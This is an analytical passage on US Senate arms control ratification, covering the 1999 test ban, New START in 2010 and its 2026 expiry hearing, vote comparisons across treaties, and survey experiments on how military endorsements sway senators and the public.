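Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association, argues that the laboratories emphasised the difficulties of stewardship partly "in order to maximize their annual congressional budget appropriations". Biden put the cost of the stewardship programme at $45 billion over ten years. Congress might have cut the programme if the directors had described it as nearly complete, or preferred to go back to testing if they had called it hopeless. The directors instead said that stewardship would work if Congress paid for all of it, which was the most profitable answer for the laboratories.

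Their letters lend some support to the charge. Hecker and Tarter both named unreliable funding or political support as their main worry, and Hecker used his reply to ask for help with funding for security clearances. He recalled that budgets had dropped steeply in the six years before August 1995, that staff had been discouraged and that some of the best were leaving. The laboratories had lost their tests, but the test ban had brought them a new mission and money for it. Two years into the new programme, Hecker wrote, "the spirit and the excitement" had returned.

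But scientists with no interest in the budget could have said the same things. They could not honestly guarantee how plutonium would behave after decades in a warhead, because plutonium had existed for only about 50 years. The directors also said things that were unlikely to bring in money. Robinson criticized the zero limit, and Hecker, in a September 1997 letter to the secretaries of energy and defense, warned against "rising confidence but diminishing competence" in those who used the new tools.

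The charge depends on a technical disagreement about whether the laboratories needed the new machines. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons since 1950, told the Foreign Relations Committee that the laboratories could keep remanufacturing the old parts to the original specifications, and the parts would be "as good as the day they were first made". If he was right, an unfinished laser was no reason to doubt the stockpile. Hecker had written that some parts could not be copied exactly because the materials or processes no longer existed, so scientists had to understand what each change would do. In the debate, Helms gave the examples of the W52 and W68 warheads, which had been remanufactured on the basis of simulations and produced much smaller explosions than their designers had predicted.

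Self-interest probably affected what the directors emphasised more than what they believed. They had good reason to mention funding at every opportunity, and the programme did depend on it. But senators could learn little from "yes, if you fund it" about how well stewardship would work, because the laboratories would have given that answer under a wide range of conditions.

### Reopening the question

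In November 1999 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced that a task force would work with senators on their objections and that the administration would consider additional conditions. Such bargaining had been missing before the vote. General Shalikashvili, one of the four former chairmen who had supported the treaty, took on the work in 2000. In January 2001 he recommended that the Senate approve the treaty and that the Senate and the administration review it jointly every ten years. The directors would then have had to judge the warheads for only a decade at a time before the country reconsidered whether it could do without tests.

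## New START in 2010: united military support and a letter from the laboratories

In June 2010 Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that the chiefs gave New START their unconditional support, which they had not given the 1963 test ban or either SALT agreement. Several Republicans still waited until December to say they would vote for the treaty, and by then President Obama had made a number of written promises.

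Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, had signed the New START treaty on 8 April. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also restored inspections, which had stopped when the 1991 START treaty expired in December 2009. The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with thirteen Republicans in favour. The treaty needed 65 votes, so it would still have passed if six of those Republicans had voted against it.

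### What the officers vouched for

At the Armed Services Committee's first hearing, on 17 June, its senior Republican, John McCain, named three concerns: whether the United States could verify Russian compliance, whether the treaty limited missile defence, and whether the administration would pay to modernise the nuclear stockpile. The military witnesses mainly addressed the first two.

Mullen, speaking for all the chiefs, said the treaty had "the full support of your uniformed military", according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The New START and the Implications for National Security* (2011). He had joined two negotiating sessions with his Russian counterpart, and the chiefs had reviewed the analysis that guided the American negotiators on the treaty's limits. He was "very comfortable" with the verification measures, which included inspections, a unique identifier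 on every weapon and data from up to five missile tests a year. He said this before the intelligence agencies had delivered their own estimate, which McCain was waiting for.

The chiefs set no conditions, perhaps because the administration had already offered what they would have asked for. In May it had presented a ten-year, $80 billion plan for the warheads and the laboratories and factories that maintain them. It also planned to spend $100 billion on the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Budget More Than Enough to Maintain Arsenal and Modernize Complex* (2010). Mullen called the treaty a meaningful step when "coupled with" the investment in warheads. If President Carter had announced his defence increases before the SALT II hearings instead of after them, General Jones might have sounded much like Mullen.

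General Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command, answered senators who thought that the cuts went too deep or that the country could do without a treaty. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010) quotes his written assurance that the remaining force would be "sufficiently robust and flexible". He testified that without a treaty, Russia could build what it liked and American planners would have to guess what it had built. They might then build too little, which would be dangerous, or too much, which would waste money.

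Missile defence was more contentious. The treaty bans both sides from converting missile silos into interceptor launchers, and Russia had declared that it might withdraw if American defences grew large enough to threaten its deterrent. Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, who ran the Missile Defense Agency, told the Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty did not limit any current or planned American defences and was less restrictive than the 1991 treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Back to Back Hearings on New START* (2010), an account by a group that favoured the treaty, reports that he was answering James Risch, an Idaho Republican. Senator Jeanne Shaheen then asked Chilton whether the Russian declaration was a military concern, and he replied, "No ma'am."

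O'Reilly was a credible witness on this point because his own agency would have suffered most from a limit on missile defence. But he could only say what the treaty allowed. Jim DeMint, a South Carolina Republican, wanted a defence capable of stopping a full Russian attack, which recent presidents of both parties had chosen not to build. No reading of the treaty could satisfy him, because he objected to long-standing American policy. McCain, who voted no in December, pointed out that the ban on converting silos was a legal limit on missile defence, even if perhaps not a meaningful one.

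Retired officials also supported the treaty. On 2 December, five Republican former secretaries of state, including Henry Kissinger and Colin Powell, published an article in the Washington Post. The Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010) reprints it. The five reported that seven former nuclear commanders agreed with Chilton that 1,550 warheads were enough. They also pointed out that a Republican president had first appointed Mullen, O'Reilly and Robert Gates, the secretary of defense. They evidently expected Republican readers to discount the views of Obama's appointees. James Schlesinger, who had helped to defeat the test ban in 1999, told Congress that it was "obligatory" to ratify New START. His support should have been more persuasive than Mullen's because he was a known sceptic of arms control.

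### The laboratories and the $85 billion plan

The laboratories' directors, Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos, George Miller of Livermore and Paul Hommert of Sandia, addressed McCain's third concern when they testified to two committees on 15 July. They said the treaty would not prevent them from keeping the warheads safe and reliable, and the chairman of JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the government, agreed.

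The directors were more worried about money. Until that year, funding for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which pays for their work, had fallen every year since 2006, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *National Labs* (2010). James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who opposed the treaty, complained that Obama's request for 2011 was still less than the agency had wanted. Jack Reed, a Democrat, replied that it was 13% more than the year before. Miller called the request a "step in the right direction". Anastasio saw a strong commitment in it but was less sure about later years, because the ten-year plan put off much of the increase until 2016 or later. He said the government would have to find ways to sustain its commitment.

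On 17 November the administration raised the ten-year total from $80 billion to $85 billion at the request of Jon Kyl, then the Senate's second-ranking Republican, who had led the campaign against the test ban in 1999. Annual spending would rise from about $7 billion in 2011 to between $9.4 billion and $9.8 billion in 2020. The revision added $4.1 billion for 2012 to 2016. About a quarter of this was for contractors' pensions, and most of the rest was for possible cost increases at two new buildings, one for plutonium at Los Alamos and one for uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

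### The letter of 1 December

John Kerry, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and Richard Lugar, its senior Republican, supported the treaty and asked the three directors for their opinion of the new plan. On 1 December the directors wrote that they were "very pleased" with it and that it provided "adequate support" for the arsenal within the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

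Kerry and Lugar could expect a favourable answer because the directors had praised a smaller plan in July. They needed one because Kyl had spent months threatening to delay the treaty until he was sure of the money. The letter let supporters argue that he had no technical reason to hold out for more. The Arms Control Association wrote a week later that the letter "should put to rest any lingering doubts" about the plan. Lugar had already warned that further delay would probably leave the Senate with neither the treaty nor the modernisation. But the directors were praising the budget. They had told senators that they could do their job under the treaty, which is different from recommending it.

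Kyl quoted the directors for the opposite purpose. On 22 December he told the Senate that they had recently written, probably in the same letter, that their plans would require "sustained attention and continued refinement", which he took to mean that costs would keep rising. His amendment, in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4892, as Modified* (2010), would have required Obama to certify before the treaty took effect that he intended to speed up the design of the two buildings and to request several years' funding for them at a time once the design was complete.

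Kyl had used Siegfried Hecker's refusal to guarantee the warheads in much the same way in 1999. The directors' remark about refinement was just as uninformative, since estimates for an unfinished building always need refining. Kyl had better evidence in the plan itself. The November revision had delayed completion of the two buildings from 2020 to 2023 and 2024, and he said senators had heard in closed session why the work on some warheads required both buildings by 2020. Los Alamos also had to put a new roof on a building it expected to stop using within 10 or 12 years.

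### When the Republicans committed themselves

The table shows when five Republican senators took their positions and what they cited.

| Senator | Last request or doubt | Position | What he or she cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamar Alexander, Tennessee | Future budgets must include the planned money (16 December) | Wrote to Obama in support on 16 December; announced his vote on 21 December | The money, inspections, military leaders on missile defence, Republican secretaries of state |
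| Thad Cochran, Mississippi | The same | Signed the same letter | The money |
| Susan Collins, Maine | Russia's short-range nuclear weapons (3 December) | In favour by 20 December | Hearings with the officers and the directors, the money, Republican former officials |
| Bob Corker, Tennessee | A condition on missile defence (20 December) | Voted yes on 22 December | Modernisation and the president's policy on missile defence |
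| Jon Kyl, Arizona | Faster funding (22 December) | Voted no | The directors' caution |

Alexander's decision is the easiest to follow. On 15 December he voted against opening the debate because he wanted more time for it. The next day he, Cochran and two Democrats on the Appropriations Committee wrote to Obama in support of the treaty and the modernisation plan. They asked him to request the planned funding in every future budget and to exempt it from any limit on non-defence spending. Obama agreed on 20 December, promising to pursue the programme "for as long as I am President", and Alexander announced his vote on the floor the following day. Kennedy's letter to Everett Dirksen had served much the same purpose in 1963.

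In his speech, Alexander said that without modernisation the country might be left with "a collection of wet matches". He had visited the nuclear facilities and reviewed the plan. He gave the military's assurances on missile defence as one reason for voting yes. He also said six Republican secretaries of state were in favour, although the article he put into the record has five signatures. He did not mention the laboratory directors.

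Collins had attended seven Armed Services hearings and mentioned the directors in a list of witnesses that also included Mullen and Chilton. But on 3 December, after all of them had testified, she wrote to Gates and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton that she could not support the treaty until one remaining issue was resolved. New START did not cover short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had about 3,800 and the United States fewer than 500. Gates and Clinton replied that the administration would seek to negotiate reductions, and that Russia was unlikely to begin talks unless the treaty took effect. Her speech of 20 December, in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4904, as Modified* (2010), quotes their answer at length. She ended it with a single sentence from the first President Bush urging the Senate to ratify the treaty.

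Corker had voted for the treaty in committee in September, before the administration added the $4.1 billion. On 24 November, a week after the new plan, he and Kyl said they could not support cuts without adequate attention to modernisation. By 20 December he was working on a missile defence amendment that required Obama to certify that American defences would keep improving and would give Russia no justification for leaving the treaty. Much of its wording matches a letter that Obama had sent to Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, two days earlier. O'Reilly could testify that the treaty allowed the United States to build these defences, but only the president could promise to build them.

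### Separating the letter from the money

The dates suggest that military support was not enough by itself. Chilton, O'Reilly, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the laboratory directors had all testified by the end of July, yet Alexander and Collins still had requests in December. In the meantime, the administration had added money, the former secretaries of state had published their article, and Obama and his cabinet had made written promises. The officers' testimony made it harder to argue that the treaty was dangerous. Alexander used it to defend his vote and may have needed it, but it was not enough to decide his vote.

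The directors' letter seems to have changed even less. Neither Alexander nor Collins cited it in their speeches. Collins wrote to Gates and Clinton two days after the date on the letter, and she was already treating the money as a point in the treaty's favour. Alexander and Cochran wanted to know whether future budgets would contain the money, which no laboratory director could settle. Anastasio had raised the same worry in July.

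Still, a director usually gains by saying he needs more, so his written statement that a budget is adequate deserves some weight. In 1999 the directors had said only that stewardship would work if Congress funded it fully, but in 2010 they called a specific plan adequate. They also stood to lose money if the treaty failed. The Arms Control Association warned that the administration might then be unable to protect their budget from cuts, and the draft resolution of ratification committed the United States to funding the plan in full. The directors therefore had reason to help Kerry and Lugar even if they would have liked more money.

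The letter was probably more useful in preventing losses. If the directors had refused to call the plan adequate, Kyl would have had a much stronger case for delay, and Alexander, who wanted to be sure the weapons would work, would have struggled to defend the plan.

The money had a clearer effect, though it did not win over Kyl, the senator who had asked for it. The former secretaries of state gave him much of the credit for adding $14 billion to the original $70 billion modernisation plan. But Kyl denied that he was negotiating over a sum and argued that the country needed the modernisation with or without a treaty. If he meant this, Obama could not have won his vote with any amount of funding.

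In the model by Kreps and colleagues, a defence specialist's refusal after such an offer should have made other senators more suspicious of the treaty. Thirteen Republicans voted for it anyway. They could take guidance instead from Lugar, Schlesinger and the former secretaries of state, and some of the thirteen also gained directly from the payment. Alexander and Corker represented Tennessee, where the uranium building would cost $5 billion or more. Under the model, the two senators' support is therefore weak evidence that the treaty was safe, however sincere their worry about old warheads.

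It is also uncertain whether these votes decided the outcome. If Alexander, Cochran, Collins and Corker had all voted no, the treaty would still have had 67 votes, two more than it needed. It would have failed only if at least three other supporters had also voted no. That could have happened, because Cochran and Alexander were senior appropriators and their colleagues might have taken their opposition as a sign that the money would never arrive.

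### Admiral Richard as tiebreaker

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026. Russia had stopped allowing inspections and sharing data in 2023, but it was offering to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. On 3 February the Senate Armed Services Committee heard three witnesses (*Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment*, 2026). Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty, favoured the extra year. Timothy Morrison, a former Trump official who had once worked for Kyl, opposed it unless Russia agreed to negotiate a cap on all nuclear weapons. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman, then told Admiral Charles Richard, a retired head of Strategic Command, that he was "the tiebreaker".

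Richard advised against the extension unless inspections resumed. He said that arms control could strengthen deterrence, but only if an agreement covered Russia, China and the United States, included all their nuclear weapons, and had verification with consequences for cheating. New START did not meet the first two conditions even in 2010, when Chilton supported it. Chilton had valued the treaty for the information it provided about Russian forces. Richard thought this benefit "very minor" compared with the weapons that Russia and China could build outside the treaty. Chilton had faced a different situation, in which he expected regular inspections and was not planning against a rapid Chinese build-up.

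Admiral Richard wanted the United States to start adding warheads to its land-based missiles and reopening four sealed launch tubes on each Trident submarine, "now not a year from now". He had declined to make an opening statement, so senators' questions largely determined what else he discussed. Republicans asked him about weapons. He told Mike Rounds that he supported buying more B-21 bombers, and he told Deb Fischer that the planned numbers were too low in every part of the nuclear force. When Tom Cotton read out a list of possible steps, from more warheads to new short-range weapons, and asked for his priorities, Richard said he would "go right down the list".

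Democrats tried to get Richard to concede points in favour of arms control. Reed asked whether the country would need larger forces without treaties, and Richard replied that it needed them already. Elizabeth Warren had more success by asking whether agreements like New START improved transparency. Richard repeated his conditions and said that agreements that met them would strengthen national security. Warren then turned to Gottemoeller for the case against letting the treaty lapse. Tim Kaine pointed out that the United States had no confidence in Russian compliance even with the treaty in force, so an extension would not make this worse. Richard agreed, but said that an extension would still stop the United States from responding to China.

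No treaty vote depended on these answers, because Russia was proposing a political commitment, which the president could accept without the Senate's consent. Wicker had already warned against trusting Putin's promises before any witness spoke. Senators mostly used Richard's answers to support positions they already held on weapons, missile defence and nuclear testing.

Both parties could quote Richard on explosive testing. When Mazie Hirono and Jacky Rosen, both Democrats, asked about his certifications as commander that the warheads did not need explosive tests, he stood by them. But he told Cotton that the United States should test "to the level that Russia and China are doing". When Rosen asked whether he saw any reason to resume explosive tests now, he said his information was four years old and that she should ask the current commander, Admiral Corell.

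## Votes compared across treaties

The Joint Chiefs of Staff have supported nearly every arms control treaty that has reached the Senate since 1963, sometimes with conditions. The Senate approved most of these treaties by huge margins, but it never voted on SALT II and it rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. The chiefs' position hardly varied, so it cannot explain these different results.

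The table lists the main treaties with the president who signed each one. The percentages are shares of the senators who voted.

| Treaty and year of signature | President | Chiefs | Laboratories | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Kennedy (D) | Conditional support | Weapons scientists divided | 80–19 (1963) | 83% | 76% |
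| Outer Space, 1967 | Johnson (D) | Support | – | 88–0 (1967) | 100% | 100% |
| Non-Proliferation, 1968 | Johnson (D) | Support | – | 83–15 (1969) | 88% | 80% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile, 1972 | Nixon (R) | Conditional support | – | 88–2 (1972) | 98% | 98% |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (D) | Conditional support | – | No vote | – | – |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces, 1987 | Reagan (R) | Support | – | 93–5 (1988) | 98% | 91% |
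| Conventional Forces in Europe, 1990 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | Support | – | 90–4 (1991) | 100% | 90% |
| START I, 1991 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | Support | – | 93–6 (1992) | 98% | 88% |
| START II, 1993 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | Support | – | 87–4 (1996) | 100% | 91% |
| Chemical Weapons, 1993 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | Support | – | 74–26 (1997) | 100% | 53% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Clinton (D) | Support | Doubt | 48–51 (1999) | 100% | 7% |
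| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | G. W. Bush (R) | Support | – | 95–0 (2003) | 100% | 100% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (D) | Full support | Could maintain the warheads under it | 71–26 (2010) | 100% | 33% |

Most of these figures come from Kreps and colleagues, but some need correcting. Their table and text disagree on the Moscow Treaty, which won 95 votes rather than 94, and on New START, which had 26 opponents rather than 24. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Conventional Forces in Europe and START I, they list the year the treaty took effect as the year of the vote. They also put Democratic support for New START at 90%. Thirteen of its 71 yes votes came from Republicans. If the other 58 were 90% of the Democrats, there would have been about 64 Democratic senators, but the party held only 57 seats. *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification* (Jeong 2020) counts every Democrat as a yes vote.

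Almost all the variation is among Republicans. Every treaty that came to a vote had the support of at least 83% of Democrats, whoever had signed it, while Republican support ranged from 7% to 100%. Apart from the Chemical Weapons Convention, every treaty signed by a Republican president won at least 88% of Republicans. That includes START II, which the first President Bush signed in his last weeks in office and the Senate approved three years into Clinton's presidency.

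In November 2010 Admiral Mullen said on television that Senate approval of arms control treaties had historically been bipartisan. PolitiFact's *Adm. Mike Mullen says past arms treaty ratifications have been bipartisan* (2010) examines that claim. The table supports it, since every treaty listed that the Senate had approved by then had won a majority of both parties. That December, New START became the first to pass with most Republicans opposed.

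Even this pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Kreps and colleagues count fifteen agreements, six of them signed by Democrats, and both failures were among those six. If the two failures had occurred at random, there would have been a one-in-seven chance that both were Democratic agreements. Even this rough calculation is impossible for the chiefs' endorsements, because it would require some treaties that they opposed.

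The vote totals also don't show the conditions senators obtained before they voted. START II passed 87 to 4, but the resolution of ratification in the Congressional Record (1996) contains eight conditions that bound the president. He had to certify within 90 days of ratification that American satellites and other technical means could monitor Russian missiles. If the treaty did not take effect, he could not cut below the START I level without first telling the Senate that the cuts were in the national interest. The Senate also declared that the United States was committed to the safety, reliability and performance of its nuclear forces, a promise much like the safeguards of 1963.

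### The Moscow Treaty and New START

The Moscow Treaty and New START had similar limits and the chiefs' support, but the Senate received them very differently. In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its strategic forces without a treaty. Russia wanted a binding agreement, as did several senators, including Joseph Biden, who insisted that obligations of this size needed the Senate's consent (Bergstrom 2014, *Rubio vs Gottemoeller*). Bush agreed to a treaty, and in May 2002 he signed one of fewer than 500 words.

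The treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. It did not require either side to destroy any warheads, and it relied on the existing inspections under START I. Senator John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". The Senate rejected his proposal for stronger verification by 50 votes to 45, after Biden joined the Republican Richard Lugar in opposing any amendments. It then approved the treaty unanimously.

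The chiefs had quickly endorsed the treaty, and John Warner, the Armed Services chairman, cited them in its favour. Their testimony almost certainly did not decide the vote, which was 95 to 0. Democrats who thought the treaty was weak still preferred it to no treaty, and Republicans did not suspect Bush of being soft on Russia. This fits the prediction that endorsements change few votes when senators see the president as a hawk.

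New START set a lower warhead limit than the Moscow Treaty, but it counted each bomber as a single warhead, so by some counts the Moscow Treaty made deeper cuts. New START also had its own inspections, which Kerry had wanted in the Moscow Treaty in 2002. Even so, two thirds of the Republicans who voted opposed New START. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council staff, told Kreps that Bush could have relied on senators' trust, whereas they "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could". McFaul had an interest in blaming the senators, but some of them said much the same. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons would not negotiate effectively.

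By the second vote, Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, the START I inspections had lapsed, and Republicans had just made large gains in the 2010 elections. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the Republican opposition came from distrust of Obama.

### What the statistical studies measure

Statistical studies compare individual senators to find what distinguishes those who voted yes. According to Jeong, DeLaet and Scott's *Treaty-making and Partisan Politics* (2006), which covers arms control in the Senate from 1960 to 2001, found that party had become more important. DeLaet and Scott used each senator's electoral vulnerability as a proxy for pressure from voters. Jeong wanted a more direct measure and estimated what voters in each state thought of New START and the 1999 test ban.

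For New START, he combined three national polls with 2,809 respondents. He modelled how support varied by sex, age, race, education and state, then used census data to estimate average support in each state. Estimated support ranged from about 57% in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80% in Hawaii and Connecticut.

Jeong then tested whether state opinion, membership of the Foreign Relations Committee or ideology predicted a senator's vote. He measured ideology with DW-NOMINATE, a score that places senators on a left–right scale using their recorded votes. Only ideology had a clear effect:

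| Result | New START | 1999 test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a more conservative score on the log-odds of a yes vote (standard error) | −8.1 (3.1) | −7.3 (2.6) |
| Same effect among Republicans only | −3.5 (1.4) | −2.9 (1.3) |
| Fit of the model with ideology (lower is better) | 33 | 17 |
| Fit of the model without ideology | 89 | 121 |

State opinion did predict votes when Jeong left senators' ideology out of the analysis, since conservative states tend to elect conservative senators. He concludes that senators represent their voters indirectly. This is a generous reading, because he estimates that support for New START was above 50% in every state, so the 26 senators who voted no probably all went against majority opinion in their states.

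The ideology score comes from recorded votes, so it reflects pressure from party leaders and constituents as well as a senator's own beliefs, a weakness Jeong acknowledges in part. Jeong also could not add party as a separate factor, because Democrats did not split on either treaty. Among Republicans, the more conservative were still more likely to vote no, but the 1999 estimate depends heavily on the four who voted yes.

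*Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) disputes that ideology fully explains the opposition to New START. It also uses scores of senators' positions, along with historical evidence, but puts more weight on polarization and elections. It argues that holding the vote after the 2010 elections made it politically safer for a few moderate Republicans to support the treaty. The disagreement with Jeong may be smaller than it appears, because his ideology score would capture much of what this article attributes to party.

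Senate votes on senior arms control officials, which Bergstrom reviews, also became more partisan. Between 1961 and 1999 most of these appointments were routine. The main exceptions were Paul Warnke, whom the Senate confirmed as President Carter's chief negotiator by 58 to 40 in 1977, and Kenneth Adelman, President Reagan's choice to head the arms control agency, who won by 57 to 42 in 1983. Senators then blocked a Clinton nominee in 1999 and 2000 and a Bush nominee in 2007. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, won confirmation by only 58 to 42 in 2014. A nominee needs only a simple majority, and none of these totals would have been enough to approve a treaty. These disputes were largely about the president's policies, so a general's assurance that a treaty was safe would not have settled them.

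None of this measures the effect of an endorsement. In 2010 Mullen gave the same public testimony to every senator, so a study of that vote cannot compare senators who received his endorsement with senators who did not. The closest comparison is between members of the Foreign Relations Committee, who heard more of the witnesses, and other senators. Jeong estimates that committee members were more likely to vote for New START, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Committee members also differ from other senators in ways unrelated to testimony.

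### Treaties that the chiefs stopped earlier

Jeong points out that presidents rarely submit a treaty unless they expect overwhelming support. He counts only seven treaties that the Senate has rejected since it voted down the Treaty of Versailles in 1920. The record of Senate votes therefore omits most of the agreements that would have failed.

Suppose a president considers 20 agreements, eight of which the chiefs would oppose. He abandons six of those and renegotiates the other two until the chiefs accept them. The Senate then receives 14 treaties, all with the chiefs' support, and rejects one. Someone who studied only those 14 would conclude that the chiefs made no difference, even though they had stopped six agreements and changed two.

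The chiefs helped keep one class of weapons out of the SALT I talks. The United States had begun to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. Kreps and colleagues write that President Nixon did not pursue a ban on these multiple warheads, in part because the chiefs would not support it. They also write that the agreement reflected the administration's own preferences, so the chiefs may have reinforced a decision Nixon was already inclined to make. The Soviet Union later put multiple warheads on its own missiles. Two decades after SALT I, the chiefs supported START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

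The dispute over START III, a planned successor to START II, is better documented. In 1997 Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed in Helsinki to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 deployed strategic warheads each, a range the chiefs had analysed and approved. Russia could not afford to keep that many and asked for 1,500. Clinton wanted Russia to accept changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and a lower warhead limit was one of the few things he could offer in return.

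On 10 May 2000 Admiral Richard Mies, the head of Strategic Command, reportedly told a closed Pentagon meeting that he rejected going below the Helsinki range. The Washington Times printed his comments the next day. Warner then called the chiefs to a public hearing on 23 May, 11 days before a summit in Moscow, apparently to stop Clinton from agreeing to deeper cuts there. The Arms Control Association's *Joint Chiefs of Staff 'Uncomfortable' With Start III Reductions Below 2,000-2,500* reports that Admiral Jay Johnson, the head of the Navy, told the hearing he was "quite uncomfortable" leaving the Helsinki framework "without the requisite analysis", and that General Hugh Shelton, the chairman, said the chiefs supported the Helsinki range.

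The chiefs said that nobody had asked them to study a level of 1,500 warheads, although Russia had been proposing lower numbers for several years. They did not say that 1,500 would be unsafe. Walter Slocombe, the administration's witness, promised that the Pentagon would do the analysis before anyone proposed a lower figure. The last comparable review had taken more than a year, and Clinton had eight months left in office, so the promise made a deal at 1,500 unlikely. The chiefs had weakened Clinton's position without opposing a treaty, and that effect does not appear in any Senate vote.

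Two years later the chiefs endorsed the Moscow Treaty, which set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads, below the Helsinki figures. Some of the gap exists because the Moscow Treaty did not count warheads assigned to submarines under repair. The chiefs may also have trusted Bush more, or seen less danger from Russia. In 2000 they had objected mainly to the missing analysis, so their later support does not prove they had changed their minds about the number.

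Presidents can also keep an agreement away from the Senate. *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* (Peake, Krutz and Hughes, 2012) found that during his first three years, Obama made executive agreements about as often as earlier presidents but used treaties far less. The paper connects this to polarization and to conservative opposition to significant treaties. The shortage of treaties is therefore partly due to the Senate, and not all of it can be attributed to the chiefs.

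### Chemical weapons and the law of the sea

Bower (2008), in *An Invitation to Struggle*, compares the test ban with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. The Senate considered both within three years, under a Democratic president and a Republican majority, and both had overwhelming public support. In April 1997 three former defense secretaries, James Schlesinger, Caspar Weinberger and Donald Rumsfeld, testified against the chemical weapons treaty, and a fourth, Dick Cheney, opposed it in a letter. The serving chiefs supported it, as did Colin Powell and Brent Scowcroft, who had both served the first President Bush. The treaty passed with 29 Republican votes. The same four former secretaries signed the letter against the test ban in 1999, and only four Republicans voted for it, so the secretaries' opposition cannot explain the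 difference. Bower attributes success in such cases to a president who leads a coalition for the treaty and bargains with senators. Clinton's aides had spent months negotiating conditions with Jesse Helms, and a last-minute letter from Clinton helped win over Trent Lott, the Republican leader. But the chemical weapons treaty was also easier to accept, because the United States was already destroying its stockpile under domestic law.

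The Joint Chiefs were united in support of the Law of the Sea Convention, which sets rules for navigation and the use of the seabed, but it did not win Senate approval. Their chairman, General Martin Dempsey, testified for it in May 2012, and the head of the Navy and other senior officers followed in June. They argued that joining would give the navigation rights American forces relied on a firmer legal basis. By mid-July, 34 Republican senators had said they would vote no, enough to block it, and the Senate never voted. Many of them objected that the United States would surrender sovereignty and pay an international body part of the revenue from oil and gas far offshore. An admiral's knowledge of naval operations could not answer those objections. His endorsement was also unsurprising, because the convention took no ships or weapons from the Navy and protected rights that it wanted.

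## Survey experiments on military and expert endorsements

Unlike Senate votes, survey experiments can isolate the effect of an endorsement. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, such as one in which generals oppose a policy and one that does not mention generals. If the answers differ by more than chance, the generals' opinion changed them. No published experiment appears to have varied whether the military endorses an arms control treaty or an international agreement on AI. The closest ones are about sending forces abroad, and nearly all their participants were members of the public.

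### Generals and the use of force

*Listening to the Generals* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver, 2013) reports a survey of 5,500 Americans conducted by the polling firm YouGov in the summer of 2012. The survey asked whether the United States should use force in various real and hypothetical situations. Some respondents read that military leaders favoured the operation, some that they opposed it, and some nothing about the military's view (Brookings, *Which Military Opinions To Listen To*). Military opposition lowered support by 7 percentage points and military approval raised it by 3, according to the publisher's announcement of the study (CNAS, *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes*, 2013).

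*Danger Close* (Robinson 2018), a Stanford dissertation, tested how military support or opposition affects public support for a president's intervention abroad. In December 2016, YouGov showed 1,000 people two short news stories, one about a small former Soviet state facing Russian aggression and the other about an authoritarian government clashing with protesters. The president always wanted to intervene, but his party varied at random, and a military source supported him, opposed him or did not appear. Military support raised approval by 2 points, and opposition lowered it by 8. With groups of this size, chance could easily explain the 2-point gain but not the 8-point loss. Opposition lowered support even within the president's own party, by about 7 points among Democrats and nearly 11 among Republicans.

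Both experiments fit the earlier prediction that officers' open doubt hurts a president more than their praise helps him. This is probably because people assume the generals agree with the president unless they hear otherwise, so they learn nothing new from praise, as with the loyal appointee in the worked example.

Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, used nearly 12,000 interviews to study why military opinion matters to people. They estimated that more of its effect came through people's belief that the mission was legitimate than through their belief that it would succeed. This fits poorly with the theory that people treat an endorsement as expert information, because officers know far more about whether a mission will work than about whether it is legitimate. It fits the political cover theory better, since a senator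 who quotes a general is partly showing voters that his position is respectable. The estimate is less secure than the main result because the researchers randomised what people read about the generals but could not randomise what they believed about the mission.

### Which officers people believe

In Robinson's first experiment, military opposition took one of three forms. A public statement by a serving commander lowered support by about 5 points, a leaked memorandum from his headquarters by nearly 10, and a television interview with a retired commander by nearly 11. These differences could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that leaks or retired officers are more persuasive. It does suggest that people took a retired commander at least as seriously as a serving one. Treaty opponents have often relied on retired witnesses, such as General Rowny in 1979, and being retired may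 not have made these witnesses much less persuasive to the public.

Trust in the military made a larger difference. Opposition had nearly three times the effect on people with high confidence in the armed forces as on everyone else. In the 2012 survey, Republicans had responded most to military opinion, and Robinson thinks trust explains this better than party does. In his sample, 73% of Republicans had high confidence in the military, compared with 46% of Democrats. But people who trust the military also differ from others in ways he did not randomise, so trust may not be the whole cause.

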